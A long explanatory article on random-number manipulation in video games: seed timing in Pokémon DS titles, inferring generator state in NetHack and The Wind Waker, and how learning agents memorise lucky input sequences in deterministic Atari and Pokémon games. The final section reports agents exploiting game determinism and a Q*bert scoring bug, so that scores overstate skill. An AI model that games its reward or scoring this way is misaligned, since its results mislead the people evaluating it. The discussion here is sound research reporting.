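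Many dates and times give the same seed, because its first part depends only on the sum of the minutes, the seconds, and the month times the day. A post on Smogon uses the seed 0x390F02B8, which needs a first part of 57, an hour of 15, and a last part of 696. On 1 August 2009, the month times the day is 8, so the minutes and seconds must add up to 49, as they do at 15:00:49, 15:01:48, and so on until 15:49:00. The post's count of such times is 52, but the formula gives 50. They are 59 seconds apart, so a player who misses one can soon try again with the same delay of 687.

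Players can reach more Pokémon within a short wait by using the clock than they can with *Emerald*'s fixed seed. The smallest practical delay in *Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum* is about 650. With delays from there up to 7,200, or two minutes, the 256 possible first parts and 24 hours give about 40 million seeds. If these seeds lie roughly evenly along the generator's cycle, they are about 107 advances apart on average. Players can therefore reach most of the 4.3 billion states with a wait of a couple of minutes and a few hundred advances, including states that would take months to reach in *Emerald*.

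Players find suitable seeds with programs such as mingot's RNG Reporter. The player enters the wanted IVs and nature, and the program lists seeds that lead to them, along with the dates, times and delays that produce each seed. The LCG can also run backwards, so a search can start from the Pokémon. drkspace's *Random Number Generation* derives the reverse step, which multiplies the state by 4,005,161,829, adds 171,270,561 and keeps the remainder as before. Applied to *Emerald*'s first state, 24,691, it gives 0 again.

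### Setting the clock and calibrating the timer

The player has to select "Continue" at the right second of the clock and also after the right delay. Smogon's *DPP / HGSS RNG Manipulation Guide Part 1* uses EonTimer, a program that runs two countdowns in a row and beeps before each one ends. For the seed 0x11111111, the player enters a target delay of 4,357 and a target second of 23, and EonTimer shows that the clock must start two minutes before the target. The procedure is then as follows:

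1. Set the console's date to 28 July 2012 and its time to 17:52.
2. Confirm the time on the console and start EonTimer at the same moment.
3. Restart the console and wait at the menu where it offers the game.
4. Start the game when the first countdown ends.
5. Go to the "Continue" screen and select it when the second countdown ends.

EonTimer also needs two calibration values, which Smogon's guide lists for each game but doesn't explain. They seem to mean that a player who selects "Continue" 14 seconds after starting the game gets the delay in the second column.

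| Game | Calibrated delay | Calibrated second | Time before the delay starts counting, on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diamond*, *Pearl* | 600 | 14 | 4.0 seconds |
| *Platinum* | 575 | 14 | 4.4 seconds |
| *HeartGold*, *SoulSilver* | 490 | 14 | 5.8 seconds |

In *Diamond*, a delay of 4,357 would then take about 72.6 + 4.0 = 76.6 seconds from the start of the game. The target time is 2 minutes and 23 seconds after the player sets the clock, which leaves about 66 seconds for the first countdown. Setting the clock only one minute ahead would leave about 6 seconds, too little time to restart the console. This would explain why EonTimer uses two minutes.

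These values are only a starting point. Smogon tells players not to change them by hand, but instead to enter the delay they actually hit so that EonTimer can adjust the countdown. Everstone's older version of the guide uses 600 for *Platinum* as well. The difference is 25/60 of a second, which one such adjustment would remove.

Smogon recommends adjusting only if the delay misses the target by more than about 6. Smaller misses are mostly ordinary variation in the player's timing, and correcting for each one would add the last attempt's error to the next.

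### Confirming the seed with coin flips

A seed close to the intended one does not help the player catch the Pokémon, because two seeds that differ by 2 give states that differ by 2,207,030,490 after one advance, more than half the range. The player therefore has to know exactly which seed the game used before going further.

In *Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum*, the hero's wristwatch has an app that flips a coin. According to mingot, the flips come from a second generator, a Mersenne Twister, which the game starts from the same seed as the main one. An odd number gives heads and an even number gives tails. The player can use the flips to check the seed without advancing the main generator.

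In the example from Smogon's *DPP / HGSS RNG Manipulation Guide Part 2*, the player wants the seed 0xC1070A66, which in 2012 requires a delay of 2,650. After loading the game, the player flips ten coins and gets four tails, a head, two tails, two heads and a tail. RNG Reporter compares this with the flips that nearby seeds would give and finds a match at a delay of 2,642. This means the player pressed 8 sixtieths of a second too early, so they enter 2,642 in EonTimer and try again.

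Ten flips have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible results, so they can distinguish at most 1,024 seeds. Smogon suggests searching 50 delays and 2 seconds on either side of the target, which makes 101 × 5 = 505 candidates. If the flips are effectively random, the chance that at least one wrong candidate matches the observed flips is about 39 percent. Flipping five more coins lowers it to about 1.5 percent. A player who already knows whether the delay is odd or even can discard half the candidates, which lowers the chance with ten flips to about 22 percent.

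*HeartGold* and *SoulSilver* have no coin application, so players identify the seed by calling a character on the in-game telephone. Professor Elm and a juggler named Irwin each have three kinds of reply, and the sequence of replies over several calls shows which seed the game is using. Each call advances the main generator by one, so the player has to count the calls as advances towards the target. If legendary Pokémon are roaming the map, their positions right after loading identify the seed more quickly.

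### When the delay or the second is wrong

A player's delays are either all even or all odd, so the reachable delays are two apart, which probably doubles the window for the press to about a thirtieth of a second. But a player cannot hit a target of the wrong parity, even with practice. Inserting a Game Boy Advance Pokémon game into the console's second slot switches the parity, although only the older DS models have this slot.

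Changing the year also works, because the formula adds the year to the delay. The seed that needs a delay of 2,650 in 2012 needs 2,649 in 2013. Smogon's current guide recommends changing the year either on the console or in RNG Reporter, but not both, while Everstone recommends changing both. The formula supports Everstone's advice, because the seed depends on the console's year, and RNG Reporter lists the right delay only if it uses the same year.

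If the delay is right but the clock is a second early or late, the first part of the seed is off by one and the Pokémon will again be unrelated to the target. The player can detect this from the coin flips too, as long as the search includes neighbouring seconds. A player who is always a second late can aim for the previous second, which ends the first countdown a second earlier and leaves the second countdown, and so the delay, unchanged. Smogon also advises against target seconds close to 0 or 60.

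### Advancing to the target

Once the right seed is set, the player no longer needs to hurry, because these games advance the main generator only when they need a number. Players still call each position in the sequence a "frame", although it no longer corresponds to a moment in time. RNG Reporter shows the position that produces the Pokémon the player wants, and the player uses up the values before it.

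The quickest way to advance the generator in *Diamond*, *Pearl* and *Platinum* is to turn the pages of the hero's journal. Each page that mentions a caught Pokémon advances it by two, because the game draws numbers to choose the wording. Once a cry has been recorded for the parrot Chatot, opening its status page advances the generator by one, as does each step in a place where wild Pokémon live. Every 128 steps, the generator also advances once for each Pokémon in the party, and since the game saves its step counter, this can happen on the first step after loading.

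In Smogon's example, the player starts at position 1 and the target is at position 145, so reaching it takes 144 advances, or 72 journal page turns. The player then uses the move Sweet Scent or the item Honey to make a wild Pokémon appear at once.

Position 147 gives the same Pokémon. Wild encounters in these games follow a variant that players call Method J. The game first draws a nature, then draws PIDs until one has that nature, and then draws the IVs. Two starting positions can therefore lead to the same PID if the game discards the values in between. If the player's first Pokémon has the ability Synchronize, the wild Pokémon copies its nature half the time, which makes suitable positions easier to find.

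A player can get the right IVs on the wrong species, because another draw selects the species. Smogon lists a case in *Platinum* in which positions 224, 226 and 230 all give the same IVs, but only 230 gives a Bronzong.

Characters who wander at random can make the player's count of generator advances wrong, because each random step or turn advances the generator by one, even when the character is off-screen. Players choose areas without such characters where they can, or open the menu as soon as the game loads, which freezes the characters.

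If some advances still slip through, the player can work out how many from the Pokémon they catch. Suppose the player makes 144 advances to reach position 145 but catches a Quirky Pokémon with IVs of 23, 20, 22, 13, 22 and 12, which RNG Reporter lists at position 150. Five extra advances have occurred, so the player makes only 139 on the next attempt, by turning 69 journal pages and looking at Chatot once. The correction works only if the characters cause the same number of advances again, so the player has to open the menu equally quickly each time.

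## Working out the generator's state from what the screen shows

A player who sets the clock on a Nintendo DS knows roughly which seed the game will use, and can find the exact one by comparing a few in-game coin flips with the results each likely seed would produce. Players who had no control over the seed can use the same method if they know the game's algorithm and see enough random results to tell which state produced them. They don't have to read the game's memory, which they can't do on an ordinary console or when the game runs on someone else's server.

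### Discarding the states that disagree

The player, or a program, lists every state the generator could be in and uses the algorithm to compute the next random result from each. The player then watches what the game does and crosses out the states that would have led to something else. The player advances the remaining states by one step and repeats the comparison with the next result. Once a single state is left, the player can compute every later number.

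Suppose the toy generator from the first section flips a coin on each advance, giving heads if the new state is 8 or more and tails otherwise. The player doesn't know the state, so there are 16 candidates.

| Flip | Result | States still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 13, 14, 15 |
| 2 | tails | 0, 4, 5 |
| 3 | heads | 12 |

Of the states possible after the first flip, only 9, 10 and 13 lead to a state below 8, so after the second flip the state must be 0, 5 or 4. These lead to 3, 12 and 7, and only 12 gives heads, so the state is now 12. The next four states are 15, 14, 9 and 0, so the next four flips will be three heads and a tail. If the item in the toy game drops on a state of 12 or more, the player knows that it will drop on the next two advances but not on the one after.

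The player was lucky that the third flip was heads. If it had been tails, 3 and 7 would both have remained possible. Both also give tails on the fourth flip, so the player would have needed the fifth to tell them apart.

### How many observations it takes

Observing a fair coin flip cuts the list of possible states in half on average, so it gives one bit of information. In general, *b* bits of observation cut *N* candidates to about *N*/2ᵇ. A generator with a two-byte state has 65,536 = 2¹⁶ possible states, so finding the right one takes about 16 bits.

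An outcome with probability *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. Each number on a six-sided die has probability 1/6 and gives about 2.58 bits, so seven rolls give at least as much information as 16 coin flips. A rare event gives many bits when it happens but very few when it doesn't.

| Observation | Bits | Number needed for 65,536 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 1 | 16 |
| Roll of one die | 2.58 | 7 |
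| A 1/16 event happens | 4 | 4 |
| A 1/16 event doesn't happen | 0.09 | 172 |

These numbers are minimums, because wrong candidates can match by chance. With the coin flips in *Diamond* and *Pearl*, about one wrong candidate remains on average after 16 flips, and the chance that any remain after 20 flips is about 6 percent.

The method needs far fewer observations if the game can only start from a few seeds. One speedrun.com thread, *Inner workings of this game and some guesswork/speculation*, describes a dice game that sets a new seed from a frame counter at the start of every round. The counter seems to be one byte, with 256 possible values, and the game replaces 0 with 1, so there are at most 255 seeds. Each row on the screen shows six consecutive dice from the generator, so there are 46,656 possible rows, or 15.5 bits. If rows from different seeds look unrelated, the chance that any wrong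 seed produces the same first row is about half a percent.

A player could write out the 255 opening rows in advance and look up the one on the screen. The most likely row is six ones, because counter values 0 and 1 both lead to it. In a two-player game, the player would also have to keep track of attacks, since each attack immediately takes rows from the sequence and changes which rows both players get.

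Knowing how a game makes its seed can shrink even an enormous list of candidate seeds. Another thread, *guaranteed route planner*, analyzes a game that scatters parts around each level. Its seed has 64 bits, far too many to search. But if the player opens the game and starts a level before doing anything else, the seed is the Unix time, the number of seconds since the start of 1970. A player who knows the time to within a minute either way has only 121 candidates, or about 7 bits. The player enters the approximate time and the locations of the visible parts into the thread's tool, which shows where the others are. This method apparently requires restarting the game after each level.

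### Finding a seed on a NetHack server

*NetHack* is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, and many people play it on the public server nethack.alt.org. Winning normally takes many hours. The server sends players only the text on the screen, so they can't look up the generator's state.

TAEB's *Predicting and controlling NetHack's randomness* (2009) explains that watching ordinary play isn't enough to find the state either. Monsters' movements, messages and other effects use an unknown number of random values each turn, so the player can't tell how far the generator has advanced between two observations. Another player, Adeon, solved this with actions that have a visible random effect, take no game time and each use a known number of random values. According to NetHack Wiki's *Random number generator*, Adeon showed in 2009 that a player who has found the seed this way can get unlimited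 wishes from a fountain.

Around 2019, Aransentin, Breggan and colleagues used the starting equipment instead. *SWAGGINZZZ*, named after their character, explains that the server's generator started from one of 2³² seeds, about 4.3 billion. They chose the Tourist, a character class that starts with many random things: between 1 and 1,000 gold pieces, a stack of darts, six kinds of food, a camera with a random number of charges, and random attributes. The gold alone gives about 10 of the 32 bits, and the group found that everything together was enough to identify the seed.

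Comparing the equipment with every seed in turn would have taken weeks on average, and the group wanted the fastest win in real time. They therefore precomputed a short code for each seed's starting equipment, partly on rented 72-core computers, and sorted the results into a table of about 100 gigabytes. Each lookup in the sorted table halves the remaining entries, so finding a seed takes at most 32 lookups.

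A member of the group then played the first turns by hand to reach a fountain next to a wall. The group needed the fountain for wishes and the wall to advance the generator, because each attempt to walk into the wall uses a random number but no game time. From there a bot took over, running a modified copy of *NetHack* with the same seed.

For each stage, such as getting one wish, the bot searched as TAS makers do with savestates. It tried the stage in a duplicate of the running program, advanced the generator by one step after each failure, and then used the successful inputs in the main program. The players couldn't save and reload the server's own copy because the server set a new seed whenever a saved game resumed.

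The character won in 7 minutes and 15 seconds and 2,087 turns. The search for the fountain took about six of those minutes.

The hardest part was keeping the local copy in step with the server. At first, one level made the two diverge every time. The game named corpses there after former players, but the bot's copy had no records of any, so it used one fewer random number. The contents of ant nests depended on when the character began the game instead of on the generator, so a replay that passed one worked only every third second. When the copies drifted apart, the group abandoned the game and started again under another name.

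### When some positions are likelier than others

The method so far treats all remaining candidate states as equally likely. The player often also knows roughly when the game reached a certain point, which makes some states more likely than others. A program can give each candidate a probability, remove the candidates that disagree with an observation, and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 100 percent.

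Suppose the toy generator starts at 0 and advances once per frame, with one coin flip on each frame. The first flip the player saw was heads, and they think it came on frame 9, give or take two frames.

| Frame of the first flip | Weight before | Flip on that frame | Weight after | Next flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10% | tails | 0% | – |
| 8 | 20% | heads | 25% | heads |
| 9 | 40% | heads | 50% | heads |
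| 10 | 20% | heads | 25% | tails |
| 11 | 10% | tails | 0% | – |

The next flip has a 75 percent chance of being heads. Without the timing estimate, the chance would be 62.5 percent, because five of the eight remaining states give heads next. If the next flip is heads, frame 10 is ruled out, the probability of frame 9 rises to two thirds, and the player should expect tails on the flip after that.

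Weighting the candidates also reduces the number of bits needed to identify the generator's state. A bell curve with a standard deviation of σ steps has about the same uncertainty as 4.13σ equally likely candidates. If a player's estimate has a standard deviation of 1,000 steps, that is about 4,130 candidates, or 12 bits, regardless of the length of the generator's full sequence.

In this method, a single wrongly recorded observation can permanently rule out the right state. A bad timing estimate does less harm as long as the right state keeps some weight, because it then just takes more observations to identify that state.

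### The squid hunt in The Wind Waker

Sinking Ships, a minigame in *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002), resembles the board game Battleship. Players call it Sploosh Kaboom after its sound effects. The player has 24 cannonballs to find and sink three squids on an 8-by-8 grid (Beard, 2020, *Sploosh Kaboom! The Wind Waker's Squid-Hunt Mini-Game Has Been Solved*). The squids are 2, 3 and 4 squares long (Zelda Dungeon), so they cover 9 of the 64 squares.

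Runners who want to complete everything in the game have to win the minigame three times. StrategyWiki lists a piece of heart for the first win and a treasure chart for the second. Winning with fewer than 20 shots earns a second chart. Boing Boing's *gamers create web tool to help solve the worst zelda minigame ever* (2021) explains that even a player with the best strategy loses most boards. The minigame comes about half an hour into a run, so a streak of bad boards often made runners start over.

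The game's generator combines three small LCGs. In the code given by ZeldaSpeedRuns' *RNG & Drop Table*, their states all start at 100 when the console restarts. On each advance, the game multiplies the states by 171, 172 and 170 and keeps the remainders after division by 30,269, 30,307 and 30,323, respectively. It then divides each state by its modulus, adds the three fractions, and keeps the part after the decimal point. The first advance gives states of 17,100, 17,200 and 17,000. Their fractions add up to 1.693, so the first random number is 0.693.

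The sequence repeats only after almost 7 trillion numbers, so identifying an arbitrary position in it would take about 43 bits of information. However, the starting numbers are always the same, so runners know the sequence in advance but not how many of its numbers the game has used by the time they reach the minigame.

Kotaku Australia reports that when the player enters the building determines which of about 604,000 layouts appears. A squid covering 2 squares fits on the grid in 112 ways, one covering 3 squares in 96, and one covering 4 squares in 80. That makes 860,160 combinations, of which about 604,000 have no overlapping squids.

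Peter Schmidt-Nielsen, the main developer, and other community members built the Sploosh Kaboom Probability Calculator, which Linkus7, a runner of the game, presented in a video. The program starts from an estimate of when the player entered the building and uses a bell curve around it to weight the possible positions in the sequence. Each position leads to one board. The runner types in the result of each shot, and the program draws a heat map of where the squids probably are. The probability for a square is the total weight of the positions whose boards fit the results so far and have a squid there.

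An ordinary Battleship calculator, which StrategyWiki describes as only a limited help, has to consider all 604,000 layouts. With a timing estimate as good as the one above, only about 4,000 generator positions would matter much, and they can produce at most that many layouts, less than 1 percent of the total.

If every square were equally likely to hold a squid, a hit on the first shot would give 2.8 bits of information and a miss only 0.2. Later hits on the same squid give less, because the player already expects them. One board may therefore not be enough to find the generator's position before the shots run out.

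Even a lost board gives the player information for the next one. A completely known board provides about 19 bits if all layouts are about equally likely. That would be enough even for an estimate with a standard deviation of 100,000 steps, which has 18.7 bits of uncertainty. If the game uses an uncertain number of values between two boards, each remaining position becomes several, but these lie close together and the next few shots can separate them.

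The program doesn't connect to the game or watch the screen, so the runner has to enter everything by hand. Linkus7 plays with one hand and types with the other. The community voted to allow the tool in speedruns, and according to Beard it works on every version of the game, including the Wii U version.

The time saved is hard to estimate. Ditchfield, in *The Wind Waker's Squid-Hunt minigame has been reverse-engineered and solved*, expects a large saving in the 100 percent category but gives no figure. Kotaku Australia expects the benefit to be less frustration more than extremely low times. As a rough calculation, a runner who wins two boards in five needs 7.5 boards on average for three wins, even without the limit on shots. A runner who loses the first board and then wins every time needs four. The larger gain probably comes from runs that no longer end at the minigame after half an hour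 of play.

### Aiming for good outcomes with an uncertain position

A separate program is less useful in a game that leaves the player no time to type. The speedrun.com thread *Extensive introduction into 3 advanced abstract RNG-manipulation methodologies for various games* describes approaches for such games, mostly using examples from *Super Metroid* for the Super Nintendo.

Early in that game, the player fights the boss Ridley. The goal in the thread was to hit him 100 times without taking damage, which is nearly impossible if he rams the player. Until his first ram, Ridley's attacks depend only on the generator's value when the player enters the room. A script listed the attack pattern for each possible frame of arrival. The longest run of consecutive arrival frames that kept Ridley from ramming for long enough was four.

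The player can walk and jump through the rooms before the fight in ways that always take the same time, because each button press has a wide timing window. Adding a jump, running through one room or going back through a door changes the arrival time by a fixed amount. The main source of variation is the opening menus, which the player has to get through by pressing buttons as fast as possible.

The player therefore has to aim for the frame with the highest total chance of success, which may not be the middle of the longest run of good frames. Suppose a player's input can land anywhere from two frames early to two frames late, with a 20 percent chance of landing on each of the five frames. Aiming for the middle of three good frames in a row succeeds 60 percent of the time, while aiming for a bad frame with two good frames on each side succeeds 80 percent of the time.

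With this method, the author got a usable pattern in 13 of 30 attempts. That sample is small, but the rate is much higher than expected by chance. If Ridley chose among his three attacks with equal probability, he would avoid the ram for the first five to seven attacks only 6 to 13 percent of the time.

The list of patterns also helps during the fight. The player knows which few frames they could have arrived on, so once Ridley does something that fits only one of them, the player knows the rest of his attacks. The player also has only a handful of patterns to practise.

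A player can sometimes shorten the list of candidates before observing anything. *Super Metroid* has a 16-bit state, but its generator is a faulty LCG whose states fall into three separate groups. Each group leads into its own loop, and the smallest loop has only 87 values. Normally the generator can't move between groups, but in rooms with lava or acid the game also swaps the two bytes of the state once per frame, which can move it into a different group.

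One room has both lava and an enemy that sets the generator to a fixed value when the player enters. The heat drains the player's energy at a steady rate. If the player enters with the right amount of energy, the game ends on a frame when the last swap has put the generator into the small loop. The swapping stops on the game over screen, so the generator is still in the loop after the player loads a save. Telling 87 values apart takes only 6.4 bits, compared with 16 for the full range.

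The thread's author also proposes a more ambitious approach, in which the player prepares several branching routes, watches random events along the way to narrow down the generator's value, and chooses the branch that leads to a good result. The author considered this highly speculative and knew of no game in which players used it. *Pokémon Red* runners do something similar when they watch two characters turn and step before choosing a path to a Pidgey. The *Wind Waker* solver applies the same idea, but a computer does the narrowing and the user chooses squares to shoot at instead of a route.

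## How learning agents memorise input sequences in deterministic games

A runner works out a generator's state to predict the next result. A learning agent, a program that improves at a game by playing it many times, can get equally lucky results without knowing anything about the generator. In a deterministic game, it only has to repeat the actions that scored well before.

### Why a fixed list can match any player

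An agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has seen so far. Suppose someone records every button a policy presses in one game, restarts the game from the same state, and has a machine repeat those presses without using the screen.

Both games begin in the same state, including the generator's state. Because the game is deterministic, the first button leads to the same next state both times. The policy pressed the second button on the list in exactly that state, so the machine's second press also has the same effect. The same holds for every later press, so the two games end with the same score.

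For every policy, therefore, some list of presses scores exactly as much, so the best list scores at least as much as the best policy. The best policy also scores at least as much as the best list, because following a list is itself a policy that counts its presses and ignores the picture. If a policy chooses partly at random, its average score is an average over the lists it might produce, so at least one of those lists must score at least that much.

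A high score in such a game therefore can't show that an agent reacts to what it sees. The proof applies exactly to the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), an interface for training and testing agents on emulated Atari 2600 games. Resetting an Atari emulator can leave different values in its timers and memory, but according to Machado and colleagues, the ALE contains code that makes each game always start from the same state.

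The proof no longer applies if the start varies. In the toy game from the first section, no frame that yields the item with a seed of 0 also yields it with a seed of 13. If the game picks one of these seeds at random, a fixed list of inputs with a single kill gets the item half the time at best, while a player who can tell from the screen which seed was picked can always get it.

The proof also doesn't make the best list of actions easy to find. In the experiments by Machado and colleagues, an agent chooses among 18 actions every five frames for up to five minutes, so it makes up to 3,600 choices. The number of possible lists of that length has about 4,500 digits.

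### The Brute

Some of these researchers wrote a program, the Brute, that searches directly for a good list of actions. It stores all the games it has played as a tree, where the root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node stands for a history, the complete record of actions and pictures since the reset. Because the game is deterministic, the program needs to try each action only once at a given node to know what picture and how many points follow.

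The Brute plays as follows:

1. Start at the root and choose the action with the highest known value at each node. If the program has never tried any action there, choose at random.
2. Occasionally, with a small probability, choose a random action anyway.
3. When the game ends, go back along the path from the last node to the root. Set the value of each action on the path to the points it earned plus the highest value at the node that follows.
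4. Reset the game and play again.

Suppose a game has only two choices, each left or right. In the first game, the program goes left for 10 points, then left again for nothing. The second left is then worth 0 and the first is worth 10. In the next game, it goes left, then deviates by going right, and earns 30 points for the second move. Going right at the second choice is now worth 30, so going left at the start is worth 10 + 30 = 40. From then on, the program will replay left, then right, except when it deviates.

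Going right at the start might lead to 100 points, but the program gives untried actions a value of minus infinity, so it goes right only when it deviates at random. If that attempt earns 25 points in total, the program returns to the sequence left, right, even if a different second action would have earned the 100 points. Each value is a lower bound on what the player could still earn.

The chance of a deviation falls as the program visits a node more often. In the reported runs it was 0.005 / log(*n* + 2) after *n* visits, which with natural logarithms is about 0.5 percent after one visit and 0.07 percent after a thousand. (The general description of the algorithm uses 0.05 instead of 0.005.) A deviation usually leads to a node the program has never seen, where it has no information about any action, so it plays at random until the game ends. The Brute therefore replays its best list up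 to the deviation and keeps the new ending if it scored more.

Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from the screen image how many points each action will bring. Both played 50 million frames of each game, nearly ten days of continuous play. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training in the deterministic version of the ALE.

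| Game | The Brute | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 3,501 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 673 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 1,397 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 4,687 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 32.2 |

These figures date from 2017, and later agents score far higher than this DQN. Even so, a program that never uses the picture to choose its actions scored twice as high as the DQN in two of the five games. In a 2015 comparison that used a different way of scoring, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

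The Brute's losses probably come from how little it can carry over from one situation to another. In *Freeway*, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. The network can learn that moving up is usually right, which helps with every later crossing. The Brute treats two histories as separate nodes even if they end in identical pictures, so it has to find each crossing anew. Random presses seldom get the chicken across, because they move it back about as often as forward. In *Space Invaders*, random shots often hit something, so a random ending has a reasonable chance of improving the stored sequence.

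The averages also understate how good the Brute's lists were, because they include runs in which it deviated from them. Even after visiting every position on its best list a thousand times, the Brute would make 3,600 choices without deviating only about one time in twelve.

### A rewarded sequence contains its own luck

RNG manipulation and the Brute's search both depend on repeating a lucky outcome from the same start, but the Brute has no table of the generator's states and does not represent random draws. If a list of actions happens to include a kill whose timing produces an item, the Brute keeps the list because the item led to more points.

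This also works for long chains of lucky events. A program that keeps the successful beginning and varies only what follows searches for each event separately, as TAS makers do. If each of ten events has a 1/16 chance, the program would get all ten in a row in about 160 tries, while a random player would get them about once in 1.1 trillion games.

An agent that keeps its highest-scoring input sequence is also selecting for luck. Suppose it tries 100 equally skilful sequences that would each average 1,000 points, with luck producing a standard deviation of about 200 points. The best of the 100 will typically score about 1,500. In a deterministic game, that sequence scores 1,500 on every replay, which looks like skill. If the game's random draws differed each time, it would average about 1,000.

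An agent that has memorised a lucky sequence also can't adapt it. If the seed changes from 0 to 13, a runner with the table of the toy generator can switch from frame 12 to frame 9, but an agent that has only learned to kill the enemy on frame 12 gets nothing.

### Agents in Pokémon Red

In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to play the first part of *Pokémon Red*, up to the events around the second gym. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with points for desired results. The agent received points for completing events, visiting new places, healing its Pokémon and raising their levels. Every 24 frames it chose one of seven buttons, which the program held for 8 frames.

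Pleines and colleagues point out that trained agents could exploit the game's input-dependent random numbers, as speedrunners do. An agent might find a sequence of inputs that leads to a strong Pokémon and then catch it on the first try. They suggest that random button presses after each reset could counteract this.

They present this as a possibility and report no case of it among their own agents. Their agents also chose partly at random, which makes long memorised sequences impractical. An agent that chooses the intended button 99 percent of the time completes a sequence of 20 choices about 82 percent of the time, but it would practically never complete the 10,240 choices in this experiment's shortest episode. Such an agent is therefore most likely to benefit from a memorised sequence soon after a reset.

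The observed case comes from an earlier project by Peter Whidden, who also co-wrote the 2025 work. His 2023 video *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* has a short chapter on RNG manipulation. According to GamesRadar's *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*, Whidden noticed that the agent always took the same apparently pointless path from Pallet Town to its first encounter with a wild Pokémon. He then found that this exact series of inputs guaranteed a catch with a single ball.

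Such a sequence fits the way Whidden trained the agent. It played 40 games at once, each covering two hours of game time in about six minutes. It earned points for the total level of its Pokémon, which a quick catch raised early.

The catch succeeded every time, which is unlikely to be luck. The wild Pokémon near Pallet Town are Pidgey and Rattata, and a Poké Ball catches either of them at full health about one time in three. One successful throw would therefore prove little, since an agent would soon stumble on a sequence that works. Ten successes in a row would happen by chance only about once in 59,000 attempts.

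Whidden's case is therefore plausible, and it is the closest a trained agent has come to the Nidoran manipulation. But GamesRadar doesn't report how many games Whidden checked, or any trial in which he changed one of the inputs. An agent can also settle into a strange path for other reasons, which a press account can't rule out.

### Searching with copies of the game

The Brute starts every attempt from the beginning of the game. A search program can avoid replaying earlier inputs by copying the emulator's state and restoring it later, as TAS makers do with savestates.

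In *Frog Soup*, Li, Hao and Fulop (2025) studied how complicated a list of actions has to be to make progress in the deterministic version of *Frogger*, in which a frog crosses five lanes of traffic and then five lanes of river on logs and turtles. Their program copied the game at every frame and tried the five available actions by depth-first search, which follows one line of play as far as it goes and then backs up to the last untried choice.

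The search took 35 simulated steps and 90 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to reach 8 points, which takes the frog across the road and two rows into the river. A ninth point took at least 1,320 more steps and 23 minutes, and the search for a tenth ran out of memory. The amount of searching needed depended on the starting frame, but trying the actions in a random order made no meaningful difference.

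Li and colleagues multiply these results by the frog's four lives and estimate that a naive policy could easily reach 32 to 36 points. The language model o3-mini, which received the positions of objects as text, scored at most 32 points without feedback about its score and reached 45 when it was also shown the points it had earned. A list of inputs found by a short search and played without observing the game could thus match o3-mini's result without feedback, although the model reasoned about the traffic at every step. The estimate assumes that the search works equally well for each life, but the traffic may be in different positions when a new frog appears.

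They consider their method the same as the Brute, but the Brute needs only a reset button and learns from complete games, while the *Frogger* search needs an emulator that can store and reload its state. Li and colleagues note that many realistic environments don't offer this.

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes Go-Explore, a more capable program of this type designed for games where points are rare. In its exploration phase, it shrinks each picture to coarse greyscale and treats pictures that then look the same as one place, or cell. It keeps an archive of the cells it has reached, storing for each one a copy of the emulator's state and the best list of actions that leads there.

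The program picks a cell from the archive, loads the stored state and takes 100 random actions. Each action has a 95 percent chance of repeating the previous one, so the character moves in one direction for a while. The program adds any new cells it reaches to the archive. If it reaches a known cell with more points or more quickly, the new list of actions replaces the old one.

Go-Explore keeps places that are new even if reaching them earns no points, so it can make progress long before it scores. The Brute ranks all scoreless games equally. Go-Explore also never has to replay the beginning, and it can't ruin a good start by deviating too early.

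This phase found lists of inputs that outscored human players in all 55 Atari games tested. In 46 of them, the lists also beat the best learning algorithms, although researchers had tested those algorithms in a harder version of the ALE with added noise. Ecoffet and colleagues regard the lists as brittle and use them only as demonstrations for training a neural network under noise in the next phase. They report this network's score as Go-Explore's result.

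| Game | Best list from the exploration phase | Network trained from the lists, under noise | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Freeway* | 34 | 34 | 30 |
| *Gravitar* | 13,385 | 7,588 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 24,758 | 43,791 | 4,753 |
| *Pitfall* | 6,945 | 6,954 | 6,463 |
| *Venture* | 3,074 | 2,281 | 1,187 |

The *Freeway* results illustrate the proof at the start of this section. The Brute scored 1.1, but Go-Explore found an input sequence that reaches the maximum score of 34. The Brute lost to DQN because it searched badly, not because the game requires a player to watch the traffic.

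The network scored more than the lists in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that the training phase is better at collecting small rewards and that the network learned from ten runs of the exploration phase instead of one. The lists scored more in *Gravitar* and *Venture*, where they may depend on timing or luck that a player can't reproduce once the game varies.

### The Q*bert bug

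In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) used an evolution strategy to train neural networks to play eight Atari games, including *Q\*bert*, in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. In each round, the program makes 798 copies of a network and makes small random changes to the 1.7 million numbers in each. Every copy plays one game. The program then combines the changes from the 50 highest-scoring copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and applies them to the network.

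One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. Instead, the platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points within the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't know why this happens. A year earlier, Machado and colleagues had mentioned, citing a private communication, that an agent can exploit a bug in *Q\*bert* with a perfectly timed sequence of actions.

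The training method suits such discoveries because each copy plays only once per round, so a copy that triggers the bug by chance gets the same credit as one that could trigger it reliably.

The network averaged 263,242 points over 30 test games, with a standard deviation of 433,050. The spread is so large because the network triggered the bug in only some games, and it got a low score in 22 of the 30. The same network played every game and always chose the action it rated highest, so the games differed only in how many frames passed without input at the start. This number was chosen at random from 0 to 30, so at most 31 different games were possible.

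The jumps that work after one opening evidently don't work after most others. This is consistent with the agent having memorised a sequence, but a network that responds to the screen and can trigger the bug only in a rare situation would produce the same numbers. The 30 test games alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

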